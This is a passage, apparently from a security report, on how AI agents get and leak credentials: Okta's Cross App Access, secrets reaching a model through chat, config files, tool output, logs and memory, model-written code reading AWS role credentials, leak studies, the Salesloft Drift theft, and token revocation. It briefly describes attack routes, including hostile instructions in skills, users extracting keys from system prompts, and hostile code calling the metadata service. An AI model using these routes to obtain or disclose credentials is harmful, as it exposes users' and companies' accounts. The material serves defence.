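The agent can do only what all three allow. In this example, it can read the team's calendars but can't book the meeting, even though the company approved write access. Okta can't override what the calendar allows, because the calendar issues its own tokens. Atlassian says its MCP server works the same way, checking the identity provider's grant and then creating its own token with its own scopes.

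Both authorization servers can only narrow the list of scopes they receive. If *R* is the set of scopes the agent requests, *P* the set the company's policy allows and *A* the set the application allows, the token's scope is at most:

*R* ∩ *P* ∩ *A*

Maria's own permissions become relevant later, when the agent uses the token, but the draft doesn't guarantee that the calendar will check them. The calendar has to match the "sub" claim, or another identifier such as an email address, to Maria's account, and then apply her permissions to each request. If it treated every token with "events.read" as permission to read all calendars, the agent could see the board's meetings, and neither the company's policy nor the grant would prevent it.

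Maria doesn't need an account there beforehand. The draft lets an application create one from the details in the grant, so an agent could cause an application to open an account for an employee who has never used it, if the application's rules allow this.

### Company approval or user consent

The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that hosts MCP, argues that asking each employee for consent is the wrong model for a company. Much of the data in Maria's work applications belongs to her employer, so it makes sense for the employer to decide which software may read it. An administrator can also examine the agent's maker and contract, which Maria doesn't have the time or information to do.

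Okta (2026) adds that people who see many consent screens grow tired of them and may approve risky permissions without checking them carefully. That seems plausible, though Okta offers no measurements and sells the alternative. Central approval also makes it harder for a compromised agent to trick Maria into granting access to her email through a new consent link. With XAA, the request goes to the identity provider, and if the company never approved email for this agent, Maria can't grant the access herself.

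But Maria loses the chance to refuse. *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) describes how employees find approved MCP servers already connected when they first log in. Maria might sign in to ask about meeting rooms without knowing that the agent can also read her messages and calendar, which may include a doctor's appointment. A consent screen would at least have told her, even if she had approved it too quickly.

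An administrator's mistake also affects more people than an employee's. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees and an agent that can reach ten applications. With consent screens, full use of the agent takes 10,000 approvals, and each careless one exposes one employee's account at one application. With XAA, an administrator approves ten connections, and one bad decision can expose 1,000 accounts. The agent still needs an ID token from each employee, so those who have never signed in to it should be safe. The administrator can limit the damage further by approving the agent only for the departments that need it.

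The OAuth drafts differ on whether an automated policy may approve access for a user. Kumar's draft forbids this, but the identity provider does it in XAA. Kumar's rule suits an agent that handles someone's private accounts, and the Model Context Protocol documentation also describes individual consent as ideal for consumer applications. Company approval is more defensible when the company owns the data.

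A company can keep some of the benefits of consent by telling employees which applications each agent can reach and having the agent ask before it does anything sensitive. The identity provider can also require a fresh or stronger sign-in before it issues a grant. That confirms Maria's identity, but it doesn't show that she agrees to the access.

### From announcement to general release

| Date | Event |
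|---|---|
| June 23, 2025 | Okta announces Cross App Access |
| September 2025 | The IETF's OAuth working group adopts the draft |
| November 2025 | MCP incorporates the protocol |
| May 21, 2026 | Parecki and colleagues publish version 04 of the draft |
| June 18, 2026 | MCP's maintainers declare its enterprise-managed authorization extension stable |
| June 23, 2026 | Okta names 26 early adopters |
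| August 24, 2026 | Okta releases Agent SSO to all customers |
| November 10, 2026 | Okta announces standard support for other companies' identity providers |

Okta is the source for the two 2025 dates involving the IETF and MCP. The MCP extension, Enterprise-Managed Authorization, uses the ID-JAG exchange to connect agents to MCP servers. MCP's maintainers designated the extension stable, but that doesn't make the ID-JAG draft an IETF standard. Version 04 of the draft was due to expire on November 22, 2026 unless a new version replaced it.

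Agent SSO is Okta's name for XAA in its ordinary sign-in service. Okta (2026) includes it in its core SSO plans at no extra cost and says that more than 20,000 customers use the product that contains it. All of these customers could turn on Agent SSO, but the figure doesn't show how many have.

Agent SSO covers only agents that support Cross App Access (XAA). For other agents, a company needs Okta for AI Agents, a separate subscription that Okta released in May 2026. The subscription also adds searches for unregistered agents, access reviews, and connections to stored secrets and custom authorization servers. The AgentCore guide uses a custom authorization server, so a company with only Agent SSO couldn't follow the guide.

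The November release lets a company use Okta's controls without moving its employees to Okta. FinWave Japan's *Okta、「Okta for AI Agents」で他社IdPの標準対応を本日から提供* (2026) ("Okta offers standard support for other companies' identity providers in Okta for AI Agents from today") describes a company that buys another with a different identity provider. An agent from the acquired company presents a token from that provider. Okta checks the token and issues a short-lived one for the systems Okta protects. Okta logs both the employee and the agent. The feature works with XAA-compatible providers such as Ping, Descope and Oracle.

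クラウド Watch's *Okta、「Okta for AI Agents」の複数サードパーティ製IdPの標準対応を発表* (2026) ("Okta announces standard support for multiple third-party identity providers in Okta for AI Agents") dates the American announcement to November 10. FinWave Japan dates the Japanese announcement and general release to November 19.

Okta had also listed support for external MCP servers for November 2026, but the release is unconfirmed. The November announcement concerns identity providers, a different feature. Okta's developer documentation from June describes external authorization servers as a separate capability from XAA, with its own configuration. A company that needs to connect an outside MCP server should check that the feature works in its own Okta account.

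### Applications that accept the grant

The 26 products listed as early adopters have different roles. Five request access: Claude, Cursor, Docker, VS Code and Zoom. Ten provide gateways and other infrastructure. Only 12 hold the data an agent would want, and Zoom is in both this group and the first.

| Okta's list | Applications that accept the grant |
|---|---|
| Early adopters, June 2026 | Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Datadog, Figma, Glean, Granola, Linear, Serval, Slack, Supabase, Zoom |
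| Ready-made integrations, August 2026 | Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Datadog, Figma, Glean, Granola, Linear, Notion, Slack, Supabase |

The August list has 14 names, but Claude is there as an app that requests access, and Archestra.AI and MintMCP are infrastructure. Notion is new to the list, and Serval and Zoom are missing from it. A company can also connect a custom application that supports XAA.

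Neither list includes Google Calendar or Microsoft Outlook, so Maria's agent would probably still need her consent or another vendor's exchange to reach them. Microsoft is adopting the MCP extension, according to Carleton, but the Microsoft product on Okta's list is VS Code, which only requests access.

Some of the listed support was also at an early stage. Atlassian still called its support a private beta in July 2026. WorkOS's *Inside the ID-JAG* (2026) reports that Okta was the first identity provider the MCP extension supported and that Anthropic had added the extension to Claude, Claude Code and Cowork. A connection works only if the identity provider, the agent's application and the target's authorization server all support the exchange. The MCP project has set up an interest group to collect reports of combinations that don't work together.

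## How secrets still reach the model and the code it runs

Microsoft, AWS, Google and Okta can protect only the credentials companies hand over to their services. An employee may still type a key into the chat, a developer may leave one in a file, or a tool may include one in its output. When an agent runs code its model has written, that code can often read credentials the developer never meant the model to have.

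### A user pastes a key into the chat

Suppose Maria's agent can't open her team's project tracker, so she copies an API key from the tracker's settings page and pastes it into the conversation. The key is now in the model's context. Kenney and colleagues describe how a pasted key can then spread to the conversation history, logs, error messages, the agent's stored memory and code the model writes. Deleting her message would not remove those copies.

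An identity service can remove the reason for pasting a key. If the company has connected the tracker to a vault or gateway, the agent can send Maria a link to a consent page, and she doesn't need to handle a key. But the service can't stop her from pasting one anyway, because her message goes to the chat application, not the identity service. The company would need a filter in the chat application to catch the key.

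A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server can ask the user for information during a task, either through a form in the agent's application or by sending the user to a web page. The MCP specification (2025) requires servers to request passwords, API keys and access tokens through the web page, which keeps these secrets out of the application.

However, the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol doesn't require applications to support the web page method. An application needs to support at least one of the two methods, and one that doesn't specify is treated as supporting only forms. If the application supports only forms, a server that needs Maria's key has no permitted way to ask for it during the task. The rule also applies only to servers, so it doesn't prevent Maria from volunteering the key.

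### A developer writes a key into the agent's setup

A system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions to the model. If it includes the tracker's API key, the model reads the key in every conversation, and any user might get the model to repeat it. A key in a tool description carries the same risk, because the model reads the descriptions to choose a tool.

The model doesn't normally read configuration files. This made-up entry tells an agent's application how to start an MCP server for the tracker:

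```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "tracker": {
      "command": "tracker-server",
      "env": { "TRACKER_API_KEY": "EXAMPLE_KEY" }
    }
  }
}
```

The application passes the key to the server, and the model sees only the server's tools. But if the agent can open files or run commands on the same computer, the model may also be able to read the file that holds the key. The security company Trail of Bits reported in *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) that MCP software was storing credentials as plain text, often in predictable places where other programs or users could find them. Automatic backups could also copy them to cloud storage.

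GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* reports that popular MCP setup guides often recommend putting keys directly into configuration files or commands. Some developers publish these files by mistake. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found exposed tokens, including one for GitHub, on mcp.so, a public directory where developers can post sample configurations for their servers.

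A gateway largely solves this problem if the developer uses it. The entry then needs only an address:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "tracker": { "url": "https://gateway.example.com/mcp" }
  }
}
```

The agent still needs a credential for the gateway, but it can get a short-lived one by signing in. The company also has to find and replace the keys in its old prompts and files, because setting up a gateway doesn't disable those keys.

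### A tool returns a secret

Agent skills are packages of written instructions and small programs that give an agent a new ability. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for Google Workspace that printed the user's access token and refresh token in its output.

Developers often print values while they look for a mistake in a program. On a developer's own computer, the text usually goes no further than the screen. In an agent, the surrounding code captures what a tool prints and adds it to the model's context. This line would therefore give the model a token:

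```python
print("Request sent with", headers)  # The header contains the token.
```

Anyone who can talk to the agent could then ask to see the output. An error message that repeats the whole request has the same effect.

A tool can also find a secret unrelated to its own credentials. If Maria asks the agent to search the company's chat for notes on a project, the results may include a database password that a colleague posted during an emergency. GitGuardian reports that about 28 percent of the secret leaks it tracks begin outside code repositories, in apps such as Slack, Jira and Confluence.

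A gateway protects against the careless print statement because the tool's code never receives the token, whereas AgentCore Identity alone gives the token to that code. Neither prevents the search from returning the database password. To prevent that, the company needs a filter on tool results, and it should delete old passwords from its chat history and issue new ones.

### Logs and stored memory bring a secret back

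Some agents save notes from past conversations. If Maria pastes her tracker key on Monday, the agent may save it with a note about her project. When she asks for an update on Thursday, the agent retrieves the note, and the key enters the model's context again. If her whole team shares the agent's memory, the key could also enter the context while the agent is working for her teammate Tom.

Secrets can also reach a model through logs. Elastic, which sells log-search software, says in its detection rule *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Runtime Prompt Containing Credentials* that AgentCore's application logs record users' prompts. A key pasted into a prompt therefore stays in the logs after the conversation ends. If an engineer later asks another agent to find out why a booking failed, that agent may read the key in the logs.

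An identity service can revoke or replace a credential it manages, which makes old copies useless, but it has no record of the key Maria pasted. The company needs to remove secrets from logs and memories before saving them, keep those records for a limited time, and replace any key it finds in them.

### Model-written code and the AWS role

Suppose Maria asks for a chart of the hours she spent in meetings last year. The model writes a short Python program, and the agent runs it. The program needs only a list of meetings, but it may also be able to get credentials for the company's AWS account from the machine it runs on.

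In AgentCore, these credentials come from an execution role, a set of AWS permissions that an administrator gives to the agent's runtime. The process works like this:

1. The administrator chooses a role for the runtime, for example one that can read files in Amazon S3, AWS's file store.
2. When Maria starts a session, AWS starts a microVM, a small virtual machine, for it.
3. A metadata service, which programs in the microVM can call, supplies temporary credentials for the role.
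4. When the agent's code needs a file from S3, it uses these credentials to sign its request.

The chart program can call the same metadata service. AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* warns that "any code or actor running inside the VM can access these credentials". The warning covers all network settings of AgentCore Runtime, Code Interpreter (a separate service for running model-written code) and Browser (which lets agents use websites).

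#### Why the vault doesn't protect the role

AWS's token vault mostly holds credentials for services outside AWS. AWS gives the role's credentials directly to the machine, without passing them through the vault, so that the agent's code can call AWS services.

The agent may need the role to use the vault. AWS's sample role includes permission to request a workload access token, which is the first step in getting a credential from the vault. A company could therefore move every Google and Slack token out of the runtime and still leave the role's credentials there. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* recommends using AgentCore Identity for all third-party services and, separately, limiting the role to what the agent needs.

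If the chart program turns out to be hostile, the role's permissions determine how much damage it can do in AWS:

| What the role permits | What hostile code in the microVM could do |
|---|---|
| Writing logs and calling a model | Add false log entries and run up charges |
| Reading and writing files in one S3 bucket | Read or overwrite any file in that bucket |
| Reading every S3 bucket in the account | Read the payroll department's files |
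| Getting the agent's token and using the Google provider | Ask the vault for Google tokens, within its checks on users |

AWS gives each session its own microVM and destroys it afterwards, so a program in Maria's session can't read the memory of Tom's session. But both sessions use the same role. If the agent keeps everyone's files in one bucket and the role can read all of it, code in Maria's session can read Tom's files.

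According to AWS, the role's permissions apply to everything the agent does, and the runtime's settings can't narrow them for a single request. AWS advises companies to assume that an agent could use every permission it has, including those its developer never expected it to need.

File permissions don't help much either. A developer can mark a file as private on AgentCore's persistent file systems, but AWS doesn't enforce the marking because the agent is the only user in the microVM. Model-written code running there could still read a key stored in the file.

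AWS also has a setting, described in *RuntimeMetadataConfiguration*, that makes the metadata service accept only its newer type of request. A program inside the microVM can still use that type of request to ask for the credentials.

#### Default roles and narrower credentials

Unit 42 found that the default roles in AWS's starter toolkit gave agents overly broad access to an AWS account, and AWS replied that such roles "should never be used in a production system".

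AWS's *Runtime Permissions* now directs toolkit users to a newer tool, the AgentCore CLI. AWS warns against using either tool's automatically generated policies in production, so a company that builds a trial with one of them has to write a narrower role before it gives the agent to employees.

AWS suggests a further step for developers who control the agent's code. Before each tool runs, the code can request temporary credentials with an extra policy that removes permissions the tool doesn't need. If *R* is the set of permissions in the role the code requests and *S* is the set in the extra policy, the tool gets:

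*R* ∩ *S*

For example, if the role can read and delete files but the extra policy allows only reading, the tool can't delete anything. This protects against a model that misuses the tool. It gives less protection against hostile code in the same microVM, which can still get the execution role's original credentials. If the execution role is allowed to request a more powerful role, the hostile code can probably request it too, without the extra policy.

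Other platforms have similar weak points, such as the private key file that an agent's code can read on Google's Cloud Run.

#### Agents on a developer's computer

Programming assistants often run on the developer's computer and use whatever AWS credentials they find there. A developer may have an administrator's role that can delete any file in the account. AWS points out that companies give people such roles because they trust them to recognise production data. An agent with the same role may not recognise production data, and it can make thousands of requests in seconds.

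AWS recommends giving agents separate, narrower roles, with an upper limit on permissions set by the company's security team. Its managed MCP servers mark each request they make, so a company can write a rule that lets a developer delete files but stops an agent from doing so. If the agent runs an AWS command directly instead of going through the MCP server, the request has no mark and looks like the developer's own.

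### How many secrets researchers have found

Academic researchers and security companies have both counted exposed secrets in agent software. Their numbers aren't directly comparable, because some counted working keys, some counted text that resembles a key, and some counted code that could leak one.

#### Academic studies

Chen and colleagues carried out the most thorough study of agent skills:

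1. They took a random sample of 17,022 skills from the 170,226 on SkillsMP, a large public marketplace, as of February 12, 2026.
2. They searched the instructions and code for signs that a skill might mishandle credentials, which left 3,156.
3. They ran each of these in an isolated container with fake credentials. Each skill ran three times on an ordinary task and three times with hostile instructions in the material it read. Of these, 1,427 did something suspicious.
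4. Three researchers reviewed all 1,427 and judged 907 to be harmless, 437 careless and 83 malicious.

In total, 520 skills leaked credentials, or 3.1 percent of the sample. If the sample is representative, about 5,200 skills on the whole marketplace leak credentials. Among the 437 skills that leaked them through carelessness, 352 exposed credentials in printed text or other output, and 107 had credentials written into their files.

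The researchers used fake credentials, so the total of 520 mostly shows what would happen to a user's real key and isn't a count of stolen or working keys.

Chen and colleagues also report that 466 of the 520 skills, or 89.6 percent, leaked credentials during normal use, but their own test results suggest a lower figure. They classed 237 skills as leaking under attack but in no more than one of the three ordinary runs. Only the other 283, or 54 percent, leaked in at least two.

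*WildCode Revisited* (2025) looked for keys in a collection of conversations about code between users and a language model. The researchers searched for text that resembled a key, then used a trained classifier to remove placeholders such as "insert_your_key". They checked 209 conversations by hand and found real secrets in 111. Users had supplied the secret in 84 of these, which contained only 34 different keys because some users pasted the same one repeatedly. The researchers withheld the list because some of the keys still worked.

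Two other studies cover more agents or servers but give weaker evidence about credentials. *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026) used software to trace how private data moves through the code of 10,655 MCP servers. It found cases of leaked bearer tokens, API keys and plain-text passwords, but its overall results also include other kinds of private data. The method finds code that could leak a secret, even if no real secret has passed through it.

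*Agents in the Wild* (2026) searched posts and comments on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It found 572 strings from 101 agents that matched the pattern of an API key. Some could be invented or expired keys, since a pattern match doesn't show that a key works.

#### Vendors' counts

GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP-related configuration files on public GitHub pages in 2025, and confirmed that 2,117 of them, or 8.8 percent, were valid. The company sells software that finds exposed secrets, so it benefits when the problem looks large, but its count is still useful because it checked which secrets worked.

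GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026) lists Google API keys as the most common type among the valid secrets, at 19.2 percent, followed by connection strings for PostgreSQL databases, at 14 percent. A connection string usually includes a password, so one leaked line may give access to a whole database.

GitGuardian can't check every type of secret automatically, so some of the other 21,891 may also be harmful. It also doesn't say in its summary how many configuration files it searched, so its count can't show what share of developers make this mistake. Kenney and colleagues caution that GitGuardian's totals depend on what its software can detect, what it treats as a secret and how it removes duplicates.

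| Source | Sample | How they looked | What they found | Did the secrets work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic: Chen and colleagues | 17,022 agent skills | Code search, test runs and manual review | 520 skills that leaked credentials | The test runs used fake credentials |
| Academic: *WildCode Revisited* | Conversations about code | Pattern search, classifier and manual review | 111 conversations with real secrets | Some did |
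| Academic: *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* | 10,655 MCP servers | Automated analysis of code | Cases of leaked tokens, keys and passwords | The method doesn't test this |
| Academic: *Agents in the Wild* | Posts and comments on Moltbook | Pattern search | 572 possible API keys from 101 agents | Unknown |
| Vendor: GitGuardian | MCP configuration files on public GitHub | Secret detection and validity checks | 24,008 secrets | 2,117 did |

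GitGuardian also analysed data from Shai-Hulud 2, an attack that stole secrets from developers' machines in November 2025. It found 33,185 different secrets in 294,842 places on 6,943 machines, or about nine places per secret on average. The figures give some idea of what an agent with access to such a machine could read, though these machines did not necessarily have agents and 59 percent were automated build servers.

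AI programming tools may be adding to the problem. GitGuardian found secrets in 3.2 percent of code changes made with Claude Code, compared with 1.5 percent of all public changes on GitHub. Chen and colleagues found signs of AI assistance in about 72 percent of cases where a skill's files contained credentials. Neither result proves that the tools caused the leaks. Developers who use Claude Code may work on projects that need more keys, and the 72 percent figure is hard to interpret without the corresponding figure for skills that had no leaks.

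### Which remedies help

#### Scanning prompts

Elastic's rule searches AgentCore's logs every ten minutes for prompts that contain AWS access key identifiers, Amazon Bedrock API keys or private keys. By the time the rule raises an alert, the secret has already reached the model and the logs. The alert can still help a company replace the key before someone misuses it.

The rule would miss Maria's tracker key because it looks for only a few formats. It would also miss a key in a tool result, since it searches only prompts. Even for AWS keys, it looks for the identifier and not the matching secret, so pasting the secret alone wouldn't trigger the alert.

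A filter in the chat application could stop a message before it reaches the model, but it would sometimes block harmless text. The software in *WildCode Revisited* selected 209 conversations, of which 98, or 47 percent, contained no real secret. A filter with a similar error rate would annoy users, who might look for ways around it. Kenney and colleagues suggest that when the filter blocks a key, it should offer the user a quick way to connect the service properly. That seems sensible, because Maria pasted the key only to get her work done.

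#### Redacting tool results and logs

Kenney and colleagues also recommend removing from logs any authorization headers, cookies, keys in web addresses, and signed links, which are web addresses that give access to anyone who has them. The company can keep the connection's name and a request number so engineers can still investigate problems.

Redaction keeps a secret from the model only if it happens before the tool's result enters the context. If a company redacts only its logs, the model has already read the secret and may have repeated it or saved it to memory.

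Software that recognises secrets by their format will miss some, as prompt scanners do. When a tool's results are predictable, the developer can keep secrets out of them by returning only what the model needs, such as "Meeting booked" and the time. This doesn't work for a search tool, because the model needs to read the documents the tool finds. Companies therefore still need to scan search results and remove secrets from the documents themselves.

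#### Running generated code without a role

Drawing Maria's chart doesn't require AWS access. The agent's code could fetch her meetings, send only the dates and durations to a separate machine that has no AWS role, and get the chart back. Hostile code on that machine would have no AWS credentials to steal. This is the most effective remedy for the risk from model-written code, because it doesn't depend on recognising a secret or predicting what the code will do.

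An agent on AgentCore Runtime needs an execution role, so its own microVM is a poor place to run generated code. Code Interpreter is a better choice if the company sets it up without a role. AWS says the metadata service supplies credentials when a company configures a role, so without a role it should have none to supply. A company can confirm this with a harmless test, as Kenney and colleagues did for their own product.

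The separate machine also shouldn't contain API keys, shared folders with configuration files or a connection to a credential sidecar. The main drawback is that generated code can't fetch more data when it needs it, so the agent's code has to do so. This takes more work to build and may slow down complicated tasks.

#### Replacing stored keys with short-lived tokens

Short-lived tokens help with every route because they limit how long a leaked copy works. Without them, leaked secrets can work for years. When GitGuardian retested secrets in January 2026 that it had confirmed as valid in 2022, more than 64 percent still worked.

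The owner of a leaked key has to disable it at the service that issued it, because deleting it from a file can still leave it in copies elsewhere. After Chen and colleagues reported their findings, developers removed credentials from 107 code repositories, but the same credentials remained in more than 50 copies that other people had made.

Short-lived credentials don't help much while hostile code is running inside the agent. The AWS role's credentials are temporary, but code in the microVM can request new ones from the metadata service when they expire. Some outside services accept only long-lived API keys. A company can keep these keys behind a gateway, give them as few permissions as the service allows and replace them regularly.

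## Revocation and the Salesloft Drift theft

Revoking a credential makes it stop working before it expires. A company needs to do this when someone steals a token or an agent starts to misbehave. In August 2025, a thief used tokens held for Drift, an AI chat product from the sales software company Salesloft, to copy data from Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. The published timelines show how long stolen tokens can work and how many parties may have to act to stop them.

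### The Drift theft

Companies put Drift on their websites so that visitors could contact them. They could also connect Drift to Salesforce, email and other systems, and Salesloft then held the OAuth tokens for those connections.

In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google security researchers Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report that the thief used the tokens at Salesforce from August 8 to at least August 18. The thief exported large amounts of data, including support cases and user records, then searched it for AWS keys, passwords, and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. The researchers think the main purpose was to collect such credentials.

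The number of victims is less certain. In CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*, Google's Larsen puts it at more than 700 "potentially impacted organizations", while Salesforce refers to a "small number of customers". Both could be true, since Larsen was counting possible victims and 700 companies may be a small share of Salesforce's customers.

The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025) published a timeline of the theft of its data. The thief first entered Cloudflare's Salesforce account on August 12, spent several days studying it, and copied the text of its support cases on August 17 in just over three minutes. Salesloft cut Drift's connections to Salesforce on August 20, three days after the copying, and Cloudflare learned of the theft only on August 23. Some customers had pasted secrets into their support cases. Cloudflare also found 104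 of its own API tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all, though it saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

Salesloft at first believed that the theft affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On August 28, Google reported that the thief had also used Drift Email tokens on August 9 to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The August 20 revocation did not include those tokens, so they may have worked for another week. Also on August 28, Salesforce disabled every connection to Salesloft's products, according to Salesforce Ben's *Salesforce Disables All Integrations With Salesloft*.

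| Date in 2025 | Who acted | What they revoked or disabled |
|---|---|---|
| August 20 | Salesloft and Salesforce | All access and refresh tokens for Drift at Salesforce |
| August 25 | Cloudflare | Its Drift user account, and the client ID and secrets for the connection |
| About August 28 | Google | The Drift Email tokens, and the connection between Workspace and Drift |
| August 28 | Salesforce | All connections to Salesloft's products |
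| By September 5 | Salesloft | The client keys it managed for Drift's OAuth connections, which invalidated the affected tokens |
| From late August | Drift's customers | API keys, at each outside service |

The credentials in the last row took the most work to revoke. Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* says that Salesloft could handle the OAuth connections itself, but customers who had connected a service with an API key had to revoke the key at that service.

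The thief took the tokens from Drift's AWS environment, where Salesloft stored them, and didn't need to trick a chatbot into repeating one. Tyler McLellan of Google told CyberScoop that one token stolen from Salesloft gave access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift. Keeping a token away from the model therefore doesn't protect it from a theft at the service that stores it, and one such theft can affect every customer. The vaults sold by Microsoft, AWS, Google and Okta also hold many customers' credentials in one place, but Drift's store wasn't one of them, so the theft doesn't reveal a flaw in those products.

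Salesforce customers had one defence that didn't depend on revocation. According to Clari/Salesloft, Drift's genuine requests came only from a published list of network addresses. A customer that accepted Drift's tokens only from those addresses should have been able to refuse the thief's requests from the first day.

Revocation also couldn't recover the copied data. In IT Brew's *Forgot about Salesforce data theft?* (2026), Cory Michal of the security company AppOmni explains that keys in the stolen data stay valid until each customer replaces them. In January 2026, the food delivery company Grubhub confirmed a data breach and extortion demands, and the news site BleepingComputer linked them to data from the Drift theft.

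### Four ways to cut off an agent

Suppose Maria's company discovers hostile code in her scheduling agent. "Revoking the agent" could mean any of four actions, and an administrator may need to take more than one.

| Act | What it stops | What may still work |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the agent's identity | Sign-ins under the agent's own name | Access tokens it already has, and any API keys it holds |
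| Refuse new tokens | Renewal at the issuer or vault that refuses | Access tokens it already has |
| Withdraw the refresh token or Maria's consent | New access tokens for Maria's calendar, unless she consents again | Her current access token, and the agent's access to other people's calendars |
| Make an issued access token fail at once | Requests that use that token | New tokens, unless the company stops those too |

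Disabling an identity normally stops it from getting new tokens. An administrator can also block new tokens without disabling any identity, for example with a rule that blocks all agents for an afternoon.

Only the last of these acts affects a token a thief has already copied, and it is the hardest to do. The calendar needs a way to detect that a token is no longer valid, even though its signature is correct and its expiry time hasn't passed.

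### How a service learns that a token is invalid

OAuth defines a standard request that a client can send to the authorization server to revoke a token. If the client revokes Maria's refresh token, the server will refuse to renew her access. If it revokes an access token, the result depends on how the calendar checks tokens. Many services check a JWT's signature and expiry time themselves and never contact the issuer. A calendar that does this would keep accepting the revoked token until it expires.

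With introspection, the calendar checks with the authorization server whether a token is still valid. If the token has been revoked, the server returns `"active": false` and the calendar rejects the request. Revocation takes effect immediately if the calendar checks on every request, but each booking then requires an extra network request, and the calendar stops working whenever the authorization server is down. The calendar can instead cache each answer for a minute, but a revoked token may then work for up to a minute longer.

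Continuous access evaluation (CAE) reverses the direction. The authorization server tells the calendar when something important changes, so the calendar doesn't have to keep asking. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) describes Microsoft's version, which became generally available in January 2022 and builds on an open standard for sharing security events. If an administrator disables Maria's account, the process is roughly as follows:

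1. Entra sends the event to services that have subscribed, such as Exchange Online, which holds Microsoft 365 mail and calendars.
2. Someone presents an access token for Maria that hasn't expired.
3. Exchange Online compares the token with the event and refuses the request.
4. The program has to sign in again, and Entra refuses because the account is disabled.

Microsoft lists other events that have this effect for users, including a password change and an administrator revoking all of a user's refresh tokens. The method works only at services that subscribe to the events, and a service that does not support CAE will accept the token until it expires.

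### How much time a token has left

Suppose the company can stop new tokens but can't cancel those already issued. If a token lasts for a time *L* and its age is *A* when the company acts, a thief can use it for another *L* − *A*. A token issued just before has almost its whole lifetime left. If its age is equally likely to be anything between 0 and *L*, the average time left is:

(*L* + 0) / 2 = *L* / 2

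| Token lifetime | Longest time left | Average time left |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| 20 minutes, as in some of Compass Security's tests of Entra | 20 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 24 hours, as in the example in the Cross App Access draft | 24 hours | 12 hours |

The averages understate the risk if the thief controls the agent. Hostile code can request a fresh token every few minutes, so its latest one will be nearly new when the company acts.

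Thirty minutes is also plenty of time to copy data. The final export at Cloudflare took 202 seconds. If a company stops issuing new tokens as such an export begins, and the thief's token must work until the export ends, a 60-minute token of random age would last long enough with a probability of 1 − 202/3,600, or about 94 percent. For a 5-minute token, the probability is 1 − 202/300, or about 33 percent.

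Shorter-lived tokens mean more requests to the issuer. An agent that works for eight hours needs 8 tokens if each lasts an hour and 96 if each lasts five minutes. The extra requests seem worthwhile for an agent with access to customer records.

Even so, short-lived tokens alone would have made little difference to the Drift theft, and finding it sooner would have helped much more. The thief first used the tokens on August 8, and Salesloft revoked them 12 days later, on August 20. An extra hour of access at the end would have lengthened that period by about 0.3 percent. During those 12 days, anyone who could renew the access tokens could have kept access however quickly each one expired.

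### What an administrator can do in each service

The vendors describe how to stop an agent more clearly than how soon a copied token stops working.

| Service | Main controls | Documented effect on access tokens already issued | Documented effect on tokens from GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entra Agent ID | Disable an agent or a blueprint; block agents with Conditional Access | Not stated for agents; CAE can cancel some application tokens at Microsoft Graph | None stated |
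| AgentCore | Remove the agent's permission to get tokens from the vault | None stated for the call that returns tokens | None stated |
| Google Cloud Agent Identity | Revoke a user's access in the auth manager; remove the agent's permissions | No timing given | Not stated |
| Okta | Change the agent's access policy; deactivate the agent or use the kill switch, with a separate subscription | Not stated | Not stated |

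#### Entra

Entra administrators can disable a single agent identity or a whole blueprint. Microsoft says that disabling a blueprint "instantly blocks all its agent identities", and it prevents anyone from creating new agents from it. Disabling the blueprint is therefore the better choice if its credential may have leaked.

"Instantly" probably refers to new tokens. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* states that a disabled agent can't receive tokens or authenticate, but it doesn't cover tokens the agent already has. For ordinary applications, Microsoft's *Deactivate an app registration* states that existing tokens remain valid until they expire, and the same may well be true for agents.

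CAE could close this gap in some cases. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, it can cancel an application's access as soon as an administrator disables or deletes the application's account, or when Microsoft's monitoring rates the account as high risk. But it has several limits:

- It works only for requests to Microsoft Graph.
- The application has to opt in when it requests a token.
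- It doesn't support managed identities.
- Microsoft doesn't mention agent identities among the accounts it covers.

Hostile code that requests its own tokens could presumably skip the opt-in and get ordinary tokens. The limit on managed identities is also awkward, because Microsoft recommends them as the credential for a blueprint, but it may not apply to the agent's final token, which is in the agent's own name.

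Microsoft published a post about this use of CAE on August 26, 2026, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026). Collab365, which summarised the post, recommends testing it on a test application before relying on it in an emergency. A company could similarly disable a test agent and measure how long its last token still works.

Conditional Access can refuse new tokens to every agent in the tenant, to agents' user accounts, or to people who try to sign in to agents. Microsoft advises companies to run such a rule first in "report-only" mode, which blocks nothing, so a company should test the rule before it needs to block anything. An administrator can also mark an agent as compromised, but this blocks the agent only if the company already has a rule against high-risk agents.

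#### AgentCore

An administrator can use IAM to remove an agent's permission to request Google or GitHub tokens from the vault. According to AWS's documentation, the agent then gets an "access denied" error instead of a token. AWS doesn't state how soon the change takes effect.

The call that releases tokens has no option to cancel one. Its "forceAuthentication" setting sends the user through the consent process again even if the vault already has a token. AWS doesn't say whether the old token then stops working at the outside service.

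If Maria's agent has already received a Google token, removing the agent's permission at AWS won't affect that token. Google issued it, so Google has to cancel it. To cancel a GitHub token or an API key, the company likewise has to go to the service that issued it.

AgentCore Gateway makes revocation easier because the agent should have no copy of the Google token. An administrator only has to stop the gateway from accepting the agent's calls. The token can stay valid without giving the agent access, as long as it hasn't leaked by another route.

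#### Google Cloud

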